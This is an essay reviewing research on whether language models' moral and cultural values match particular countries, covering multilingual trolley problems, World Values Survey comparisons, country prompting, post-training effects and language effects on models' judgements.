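In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the Moral Machine into a multilingual test for models. They wrote 460 short English vignettes covering the six attributes of the characters and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They reviewed some translations themselves and paid online workers to assess quality in 44 languages. They presented each vignette with the two groups in both orders, and ended the prompt partway through a sentence about whom the car should save, which pushed the model to choose.

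The nineteen models included GPT-3, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. All date from 2024 or earlier. Jin and colleagues described each model by six shares, such as how often it spared the young, and measured its distance from the people in the corresponding countries:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences between the model's shares and people's)

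The score ranges from 0, a perfect match with human preferences, to about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6, and GPT-4o mini scored worst. Jin and colleagues concluded that few of the models matched human preferences closely.

Even 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give worldwide human effects that correspond to sparing humans over pets 80 per cent of the time, the larger group 85, the young 75, people of high status 65, the fit 60 and women 55. A model that chose at random would have a share of 50 per cent on all six, and its score would be

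√(0.30² + 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.56

A model that always sided with the human majority would score about 0.78, which is worse. These figures are rough because Jin and colleagues compared models with people country by country, but they still show that the score penalises a model for being too consistent as well as for disagreeing with people. GPT-4o mini did badly largely because it was too consistent. For instance, it spared humans over animals every time, and it was nearly as absolute about other attributes.

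The models' preferences also changed with the language of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals in Georgian, Filipino and Maltese than in other languages, and in Hungarian and Kazakh it was indifferent between fit and unfit people. Its answers in English and Finnish resembled its answers in Chinese. These groupings don't look much like the clusters of countries in the Moral Machine, so the model was probably not adopting the preferences of each language's speakers. Some of the variation may come from wording alone. When the researchers paraphrased prompts in fourteen languages, at least four of the five versions got the same answer in only 76 per cent of cases.

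Jin and colleagues found that, for most models, misalignment was unrelated to how many people speak a language, even though models usually perform worse in languages with little training text. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This is only partly encouraging. The number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text a language has, since a language can have many speakers and few web pages. The human data are also weaker for small languages. The Moral Machine was never available in Swahili, for example, so the researchers compared the models' Swahili answers with those of people who had used the site in another language or relied on its pictures. A model can also be equally far from everyone because it matches nobody well.

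### Later models

No one seems to have repeated the multilingual test on newer models. The reruns from 2025 and 2026 compare models with the worldwide average instead of with particular countries.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, the newest from late 2024. The table shows three of the nine effects. A positive number means a preference for the group named first.

| | Humans over pets | Fit over less fit | Pedestrians over passengers |
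|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | −0.1 | above 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | above 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

All four models put more weight on human life than people did, and all four favoured less fit characters, whereas people favoured fitter ones. Claude 3 Opus also favoured people of low status. Like the Southern cluster, it strongly preferred women, but that cluster favours fit and high-status characters, so the model does not belong in it. Updates could also reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, while a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly. That change is hard to explain by any society's values.

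*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, including DeepSeek V3.2. Larger models were closer to the human average, by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance from the human average. Nearly all the models came from 2024 and 2025, and Takemoto used outside estimates of size for those whose companies do not publish it.

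A model can be closer to the worldwide average without being closer to a particular society. Two models at the same distance from the average could lie in opposite directions, one towards Japan and the other towards Brazil. The data for 130 countries are public, so researchers could calculate each model's distance from every country without rerunning the models.

In a smaller comparison from January 2026, models again gave uniform answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet a trolley problem that Persian-speaking students of English had answered in an earlier study. Both models chose to flip a switch. Of the students, 34 per cent would do the same, 27 per cent would push a man and 39 per cent would do nothing.

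### Villagers and internet users

The intentions study and the Moral Machine have nearly opposite strengths. Barrett and colleagues asked a few hundred people in known communities about wrongs that people everywhere deal with, such as theft. The Moral Machine has enough answers to measure nine preferences in 130 countries, but they come from people who sought out a website and judged accidents almost none of them will face.

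The sacrifice dilemmas mainly show how a model weighs one consideration against another, such as the number of lives against the age of the victims. The answers about gender and status are harder to interpret, because developers train models to avoid discrimination. Jin and colleagues found that newer models often refused to choose, particularly on sensitive attributes such as gender. A refusal may come from a company's policy and reveal little about which society the model resembles. It may also be defensible. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, so a model that ignores age is consistent with the commission's rule, even though most visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young.

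The stories about intent are closer to what people ask chatbots, such as whether to forgive a neighbour who caused damage by mistake. Their results also depend less on how a model uses the rating scale, because they compare its ratings of two versions of the same act. A model that rates every act "very bad" would still need checking, since its ratings would show no difference between the versions and could be mistaken for a match with those from Yasawa.

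People on Yasawa excused self-defence but not an honest mistake. A model told to answer as a Yasawa villager should do the same. If it has learned only that some small-scale societies ignore intentions, it may reject both excuses.

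## Which populations do models' survey answers resemble, and does naming a country change them?

Most studies of whose values a model holds use surveys rather than games or dilemmas. Field experimenters distrusted surveys and preferred choices with real stakes, but a survey costs almost nothing to run on a model, and interviewers have already asked people in some 90 countries the same questions. Survey organisations choose these people to represent each country's adults, so they are a better sample than the Moral Machine's volunteers.

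Multiple-choice questions may hide part of a model's default, though. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how often answers from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fit local norms in 75 countries. When the models wrote freely, their answers fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. When they picked from a list of options, the gap was 11 points at most, and Gemma showed no gap.

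### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, mostly through face-to-face interviews in people's homes. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used that wave's answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the survey in a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance and personal freedom. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, obedience and national pride, to secular-rational ones. A country's position depends on ten indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as happiness, trust in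 other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to homosexuality and to abortion, post-materialism (roughly, ranking free speech above order and stable prices) and an index of whether children should learn independence or obedience.

To place a country, researchers turn each person's answers into numbers and put the ten indicators on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sums that best capture how the answers vary together. The country's averages on the first two sums give its coordinates. To place a model, researchers give it the same questions and apply the weights they calculated from people. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, the last step is

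x = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01

A model with sums of 1 and 0.5 is at x = 2.19 and y = 0.80 on the map. A country with sums of 0 and 0 is at x = 0.38 and y = −0.01, so the straight-line distance between them is 1.98. Rewording a prompt can move a model on the map, so small distances mean little.

Some of the ten indicators suit a model badly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some of the survey's questions are more about people's experience than their values. For example, the indicators include petition signing and national pride, but a model has never signed a petition and has no nationality.

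### GPT in 2023 and 2024

Atari and colleagues gave the survey to OpenAI's GPT in 2023, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT with people on 262 variables. Its closest matches were the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

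For each nation, Atari and colleagues then calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the national averages. This similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States rose (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). It correlated even more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85 for both). GPT may therefore have resembled rich countries in general more than the United States in particular.

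GPT also resembled people in rich Western countries in how it grouped objects. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in these countries tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair shampoo with hair, because shampoo is used on hair. On twenty such triads, GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

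Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only the ten map questions but compared GPT with 107 countries and territories. They tested GPT-3, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and GPT-4o (May 2024). All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression and were most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time.

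Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being", or used similar wording, so their results reflect GPT's idea of the average person as well as its defaults. Atari and colleagues had asked GPT how an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD countries do, while people elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles.

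### Claude Sonnet 4 and 90 countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested a newer model more thoroughly. He chose 55 questions from the survey's seventh wave, favouring those on which countries disagree most, and compared the answers of Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025 version) with data from 90 countries. He first asked each question five times as originally worded, telling Claude to pick the option that best represented its view. He then rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a father whose son has just come out as gay and whose own parents want him to say that being gay is wrong.

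Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. The ranking is imprecise because only 52 questions were usable. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.92 for Germany and from 0.63 to 0.86 for the United States.

The nearest country also depended on the measure. It was Germany by correlation, Denmark on the two axes of the cultural map, and New Zealand on a map that Pourdavood drew from all the questions. But the three measures agreed on the region, and the Netherlands came second on each.

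*Speak vs. Know* (2026) instead finds that the United States is the best match for all six models it tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. It compares the distribution of answers that each model states in words with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions. The United States' lead was often small. The DeepSeek model, for example, scored 0.911 for the United States and 0.908 for Chile. The difference from Pourdavood's result may come from the models or the questions, but the method probably matters too. Americans are divided on religion and abortion, so a model that states a spread of answers can match them well, while a model that gives one liberal answer every time will look more like a country where most people agree with that answer.

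Claude was consistent, giving identical answers to 40 of the 47 questions it answered more than once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had almost the same profile (correlation 0.96). When Pourdavood removed the instruction to pick an option, Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but the answers it still gave hardly changed. Many of the refusals were on questions about religion, so the profile contains little information about a subject on which countries differ greatly.

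### More extreme than any country

On 31 of those 47 questions, Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. The table gives some examples.

| Question (scale) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Men make better leaders (1–4, 4 = strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
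| Would not mind drug addicts as neighbours (1–2, 2 = would not mind) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |
| Incomes should be more equal (1–10, 1 = full agreement) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. That is true of populations, but it is less strange than it sounds, because he compares a single respondent with national averages. A country's average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone there chooses that end. On the question about drug addicts, a person can only score 1 or 2, and all 90 national averages fall between those scores, so anyone who answers it also falls outside the range of countries.

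The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the longer scales. If four fifths of a country's people answer 10 on homosexuality and the rest answer 5, the average is 9, but Claude's answer of 10 is the most common one. Claude's answer of 2 on incomes is more informative, because 2 is not the end of the scale and the nearest national average is more than two points away, but many individuals may also answer 2.

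A person who gave all of Claude's answers would be unusual. The survey's individual responses are public, so researchers could count how many people come close. If many do, perhaps young graduates in Copenhagen or Amsterdam, Claude resembles a kind of person found in several countries rather than a nation. If almost none do, it resembles nobody in particular. Naming the closest country cannot settle this, because even a random set of answers has one. Atari and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when GPT was closest to WEIRD countries overall but an outlier among all the nations on two of the main dimensions of the data.

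Models other than Claude also give extreme answers. *The Economist* put survey questions to 25 leading models in July 2026 (quoted at length in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models*, 2026). Most of the models were in the same quarter of the cultural map as the Western liberal democracies, but generally more secular and further towards self-expression. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, as it was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly all the countries.

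### Naming a country

Tao and colleagues also tested cultural prompting, telling each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought the model's answers closer to the country's real survey answers for 71 per cent of countries with GPT-4o and 81 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real ones fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's.

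The effect of naming a country varied widely. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, it rose from 0.20 when GPT-4o was told to be an average human being to 2.43 when it was told to be a Finn, so naming the country moved its answers at least 2.2 units across the map. Switzerland and Luxembourg showed the same pattern as Finland.

Most chatbot users do not ask the model to play a role, but they may mention where they live. Pourdavood therefore added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" to his requests for advice, using twelve countries. Another copy of Claude read each reply and estimated its position on the original survey scale. Naming a country moved the advice by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and no country had a statistically significant effect. In three quarters of the comparisons with survey data, the position did not change. When it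 did, it moved towards the named country's average 60 per cent of the time.

Pourdavood writes that Claude adjusted its framing to the user's country while keeping its position. But in his data, even the framing appears to have depended mainly on the topic. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80 per cent of replies about gender and family, but in only 13 per cent of those about the morality of acts such as abortion and euthanasia. On those moral questions, it usually presented several views and leaned towards one. This mix was much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden. Claude left the matter to the user's values or culture in only 3.5 per cent of replies.

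Jeripity Venkata found a larger effect using ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a parent's objection to a career. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to an English request made the advice less individualist by 0.55 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. He warns that these estimates rest on a single set of answers to requests that named no country.

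The two results may be compatible. Jeripity Venkata had other models score how individualist each reply was, so a reply that said more about the parents' feelings could get a lower score even if it made the same recommendation. The wording also differs, since someone who says they are writing from Egypt may be a visitor, while someone who says they are from India is describing themselves.

Even after these shifts, Jeripity Venkata found the advice more individualist than local opinion, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey average. He attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan. This is plausible, but each gap is calculated by subtracting a national survey average from a score for a piece of advice. For the dilemma about mental health stigma, for example, the survey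 question was how important religion is in people's lives. A 3 may not mean the same on both scales, so the size of each gap is much less certain than the differences between topics. Relative to the survey answers, the models were most individualist about marriage and women's careers, and more deferential about challenging a manager.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of naming a country, using 101 survey questions and thirteen countries. They told the model where the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They also tried changing only the language. They scored each method by

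gain = distance from people's answers before − distance after

where "before" means the model's answer in English with no country named, and distances run from 0 to 1. A negative gain means that the answers moved away from people's.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
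| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming a country worked about equally well. Prediction's advantage over role-play suggests that telling a model to be a Jordanian does not draw out all the information it has about Jordanians.

The gains were small. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its default answers by 0.261 on average but were only 0.073 closer to people's, leaving a distance of 0.270. Some of that distance is unavoidable because the model gave one answer to each question, and if a country splits evenly between yes and no, either answer is 0.5 away. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions. Naming a society changes a model's answers more reliably than it makes them accurate,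 as it did with the GPT-3.5 agents that played the ultimatum game as Hadza or Tsimane.

### DeepSeek between the United States and China

If a model took its values from its maker's country, a Chinese model should answer more like Chinese people. In December 2025, Luther and Brown tested this with DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 and four OpenAI models. They used a different survey, psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24 questions, which score countries on six dimensions such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's, and called a total of 90 or less a strong match.

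When prompted in English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3 gave answers closer to those of the United States (a distance of 68.5) than GPT-5 (76.75) or GPT-4o (86.5) did. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers prompted them in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people. GPT-4.1 was the only model to match China strongly, with a distance of 89.25 when prompted in Chinese with no country named. GPT-4, the oldest of the six models, matched neither country, though it was closer to China in English.

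Telling the six models in English to answer as Chinese people reduced their total distance from China by 30 per cent. Prompting them in Chinese without that identity reduced it by 15 per cent, and adding the identity in Chinese reduced the remaining distance by another 7.5 per cent. Telling the models in English to answer as Americans slightly worsened their match with the United States, since most of them were already close to it.

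These results are evidence against the idea that a model answers like people from its maker's country, but they don't show that DeepSeek's answers are closest to those of Americans. Luther and Brown compared the models with only two countries, so DeepSeek-V3 might be even closer to Australia or Germany. They also shifted the scores so that the range of results was centred on 50, which favours the country whose scores are nearer the middle.

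### Training text or post-training?

A model's training text clearly affects its survey answers. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud" to be a British citizen and put more weight on law and order than those of any leading model. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers leaned towards self-expression even before OpenAI introduced the training on human ratings that it used for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were much more secular than GPT-3's. Human ratings may have caused that shift, but OpenAI also made other changes between the two models.

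Pourdavood suspects that the cause is Anthropic's constitution, a written list of principles that the company uses in post-training. One principle is to choose the least discriminatory response. It sets no limit on how far to go, so a model that follows it consistently will end up at the end of every scale it applies to. This explains the pattern of Claude's answers well. But *The Economist* found that most leading models lie beyond the Western countries they resemble, and the companies that built them do not all use Anthropic's constitution. Pourdavood says that similar results from other developers' models would make the constitution a less likely cause. Grok's position suggests that developers' choices still matter, unless xAI trained it on very different text.

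Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and let the model choose which place to answer about. They put the English questions to twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. Before post-training, the models spread their answers fairly widely across countries. Afterwards, most named more countries in total but concentrated heavily on the United States and Japan.

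The researchers scored how evenly each model spread its answers, with higher scores meaning a more even spread. The score fell in eleven of the twelve models. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developer also publishes an intermediate version, it fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and was 0.64 at the end of post-training. Most of the narrowing in OLMo 2 therefore came from supervised fine-tuning rather than from the later training on preferences.

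The training data are consistent with this. Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural content in post-training data than in pretraining text. The growing proportion of mathematics and code is not the only reason, because the share of cultural content also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88 per cent in pretraining to 49 per cent in fine-tuning and 36 per cent in preference data. Some of the drop may come from the method, because they labelled whole documents from pretraining but only users' requests from the later stages, and a short request has less room to mention a festival or a custom.

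None of this shows directly that fine-tuning changes a model's values. A model that keeps choosing Japan as its example does not answer surveys as Japanese people do. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also had to give the untuned models unfinished sentences instead of questions, which may have affected the comparison. The evidence is strongest for a combined effect, in which the training text makes models lean towards the values of rich Western countries and post-training can narrow or redirect that lean. Researchers could test this by giving the World Values Survey to each published version of OLMo and checking at which stage its answers move beyond those of any country.

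## Do models express different values in different languages?

Luther and Brown and Jeripity Venkata found that a model's answers can change when only the language of the prompt changes. These changes may reflect the values of the people who speak each language, but they can also have causes unrelated to values.

### Four possible causes

A model can answer the same question differently in two languages without having learned different values. Suppose a researcher asks a model in English whether it is fair to keep 70 coins out of 100, then asks again in another language and gets a different answer. The translation may mistakenly use a word for "borrow" where the English has "keep". Even a careful translation may change the question if the language has no single word for "fair", only words closer to "equal", "lawful" or "customary". The model may have read too little of the language in training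 to understand it well, and so answer more or less at random. Or the model may have learned a different value, because the people who wrote its training text in that language thought 70 coins a proper share for, say, an older brother.

Translation mistakes are the easiest to check. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate nine moral dilemmas for a test of GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat 70B. Native speakers of Hindi, Spanish, Swahili, Russian and Chinese suggested changing only a word or two in each, for style, and back-translation into English preserved the meaning. Back-translation is less useful when an English word has no equivalent in the other language, because a word that means "equal" to its readers may still be translated back as "fair".

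Khandelwal and colleagues also found signs that the models were less able in some languages. Their test measures how far a respondent reasons from general principles instead of self-interest or convention. Scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in the other languages, and ChatGPT in Hindi did no better than chance. The researchers had to drop Arabic because answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 were cut off at the length limit. But ability cannot explain every difference, since the models scored well in both English and Russian and still gave different verdicts in the two languages.

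### Bilingual people

People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 725 people whether they would push a man to his death to save five others. Each was a native speaker of either Spanish or English and knew the other as a foreign language. The table shows how many said they would push him.

| | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
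|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Each group pushed more than twice as often when asked in its foreign language. Norms more favourable to sacrifice in Spanish would not explain this, because they should have made both groups push more often in Spanish. Confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because people were about as likely to choose to flip a switch in their native language (81 per cent) as in a foreign one (80 per cent).

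Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language arouses less emotion, which leaves people freer to judge by the number of lives saved. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed judgements only in the one that involves pushing someone. They proposed that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to call to mind.

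Later work found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 estimates from 9,672 people and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, and there was no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes even the effect for direct harm as very small.

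A language model has no native language, so neither explanation easily applies to it. The human experiments are still relevant because they show that a language can change people's moral judgements without conveying its speakers' culture.

### Agreement with speakers of six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgement in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A later revision covers thirteen open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One of the study's four sets of dilemmas, UniMoral, has separate verdicts from native speakers of each language. This removes two advantages English usually has in such tests, where English speakers supply the "right" answers and all other languages are tested in translation.

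Agreement was still highest in English. The researchers measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The Hindi score is too low to be explained only by the models holding English speakers' values and applying them to everyone. On a yes-or-no task where people split evenly, a model that guessed at random would score about 0.50, and one that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. If the Hindi task was similar, the models either failed to engage with the dilemmas or disagreed with Hindi speakers on nearly everything. Weak ability is the more likely explanation. Disagreement among voters could also lower the score for some languages, because it makes the majority verdict harder to match.

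The models' explanations for their verdicts varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical reasoning in answers from Qwen3.5-27B, their best performer. Qwen reasoned mainly from consequences in five languages and mainly from duty in Hindi. The researchers connect the Hindi result with the weight that South Asian traditions give to duty. The result might also have arisen because the model wrote shorter explanations in Hindi than in the other languages.

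### Reading in one language, reasoning in another

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model could read a dilemma in Chinese and reason about it in English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied these two languages separately, using 847 personal conflicts from Reddit, where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

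An invented example shows how the design works. Suppose a model finds the writer at fault in these shares of cases:

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in English | 40% | 33% |
| Reads in Chinese | 37% | 29% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the result by 7 points in the first row and 8 in the second, an average of 7.5. Changing the language of the dilemma moves it by 3 and 4 points, an average of 3.5. A researcher who compared only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions would see an 11-point gap but could not tell how much of it came from each change.

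Averaged across nine models, changing the language a model reasoned in moved its verdicts by 7.2 points on the Reddit conflicts and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas. Changing the language of the dilemma moved them by 3.5 and 3.3 points. Models differed widely. Both effects were under 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4, while the reasoning language moved the verdicts of Baidu's Ernie 4.5 by more than 20. The pattern held when Li and colleagues replaced the original translations with Google's, so faulty translation does not explain it.

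However, the instruction that set the reasoning language also gave the model an identity: "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Part of the effect may come from this cultural prompting. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it, so role-play probably explains only some of the shift. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts.

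The severity of the models' verdicts seems to have changed more across the language conditions than the relative importance of the considerations behind them. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking stayed much the same across conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88.

### Languages and corruption

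A more ambitious hypothesis is that the text in a language reflects its speakers' experience of government. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write about bribery as a way of getting by, and a model trained on that writing may treat bribery as more acceptable in that language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live under some of the world's least corrupt institutions, to Bengali. Six models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, rated how acceptable various acts were on a five-point scale.

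Powdthavee registered his predictions before collecting the data. The first study collected 48,128 ratings on questions that openly mentioned problems such as informal payments to officials, and none of the planned tests supported his predictions. He suspected that such wording triggers a standard reply, which models learn in post-training and give in every language. He therefore added versions of the questions to the second study that left the state of the institutions unclear.

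The main comparison failed again. Ratings varied somewhat more between languages in the unclear versions than in the explicit ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.086). Ratings of the unclear versions did vary more than ratings of purely personal dilemmas (p = 0.007), but this was a secondary test. Ratings also did not reliably differ more between languages whose speakers live under more different institutions (r = 0.16, p = 0.21). This correlation rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a choice he made after seeing that Chinese did not fit.

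One registered prediction did succeed. The correlation was higher in the unclear versions than in the explicit ones (p = 0.036). However, the test treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, though every language appears in eight of them, so it overstates the evidence. The differences between languages were also small. Even in the unclear dilemma that divided them most, the languages' average ratings had a standard deviation of about a third of a point. GPT-4o also wrote the versions in all nine languages, so the wording may differ between them. Powdthavee treats the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for a new study, which seems right.

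### Bargaining in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had pairs of older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) bargain with each other. They kept the rules in English but told the agents to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. They ran 360 rounds of an ultimatum game in each language. Players could exchange several messages before settling, so the game was closer to haggling than to the single take-it-or-leave-it offer of the field studies.

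| Language | Games ending in acceptance | Average first offer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but not in Hindi. Only Punjabi had clearly lower first offers. Negotiations took longer in all three languages, but neither player's earnings differed significantly from those in English.

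Two other games also produced null results. When one model sold an item to another, language had no significant effect on who got the better price, though haggling took longer in Punjabi. When models traded two kinds of goods, they exchanged more in the Indian languages than in English (about 19 units versus 16) but ended up with similar totals.

The English agents in the main experiment received no instruction about language, so the instruction may account for part of the difference. Sinha and colleagues reworded it and wrote it in the local script, and got similar results. This makes a quirk of wording a less likely explanation, but the difference could still reflect weak ability in the language rather than bargaining norms. Two agents that express themselves poorly in Gujarati may fail to agree for that reason alone. The low Punjabi offers would be evidence of Punjabi norms only if Punjabi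 speakers also made low offers in the same game.

### Claude's conversations in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used real conversations, whereas experiments like these use questions that researchers invented. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something without a single right answer, such as advice about a job. The sample drew equally on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and on the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

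Claude then marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in the replies. A statistical method similar to the one behind the cultural map in the previous section reduced these marks to four axes, based on which values tended to appear together. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Without these adjustments, replies would look warmer in a language whose users mostly ask about heartbreak than in one whose users mostly ask about contracts.

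| Axis | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Warmth here includes encouragement, humour and praise for the user's ideas. Rigour means correcting details and asking for evidence, candour means admitting doubts and errors, and execution means delivering a polished result. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

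The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in the values that Claude marked. This figure measures how well the axes summarise the conversations, not how much of what Claude expresses is due to language.

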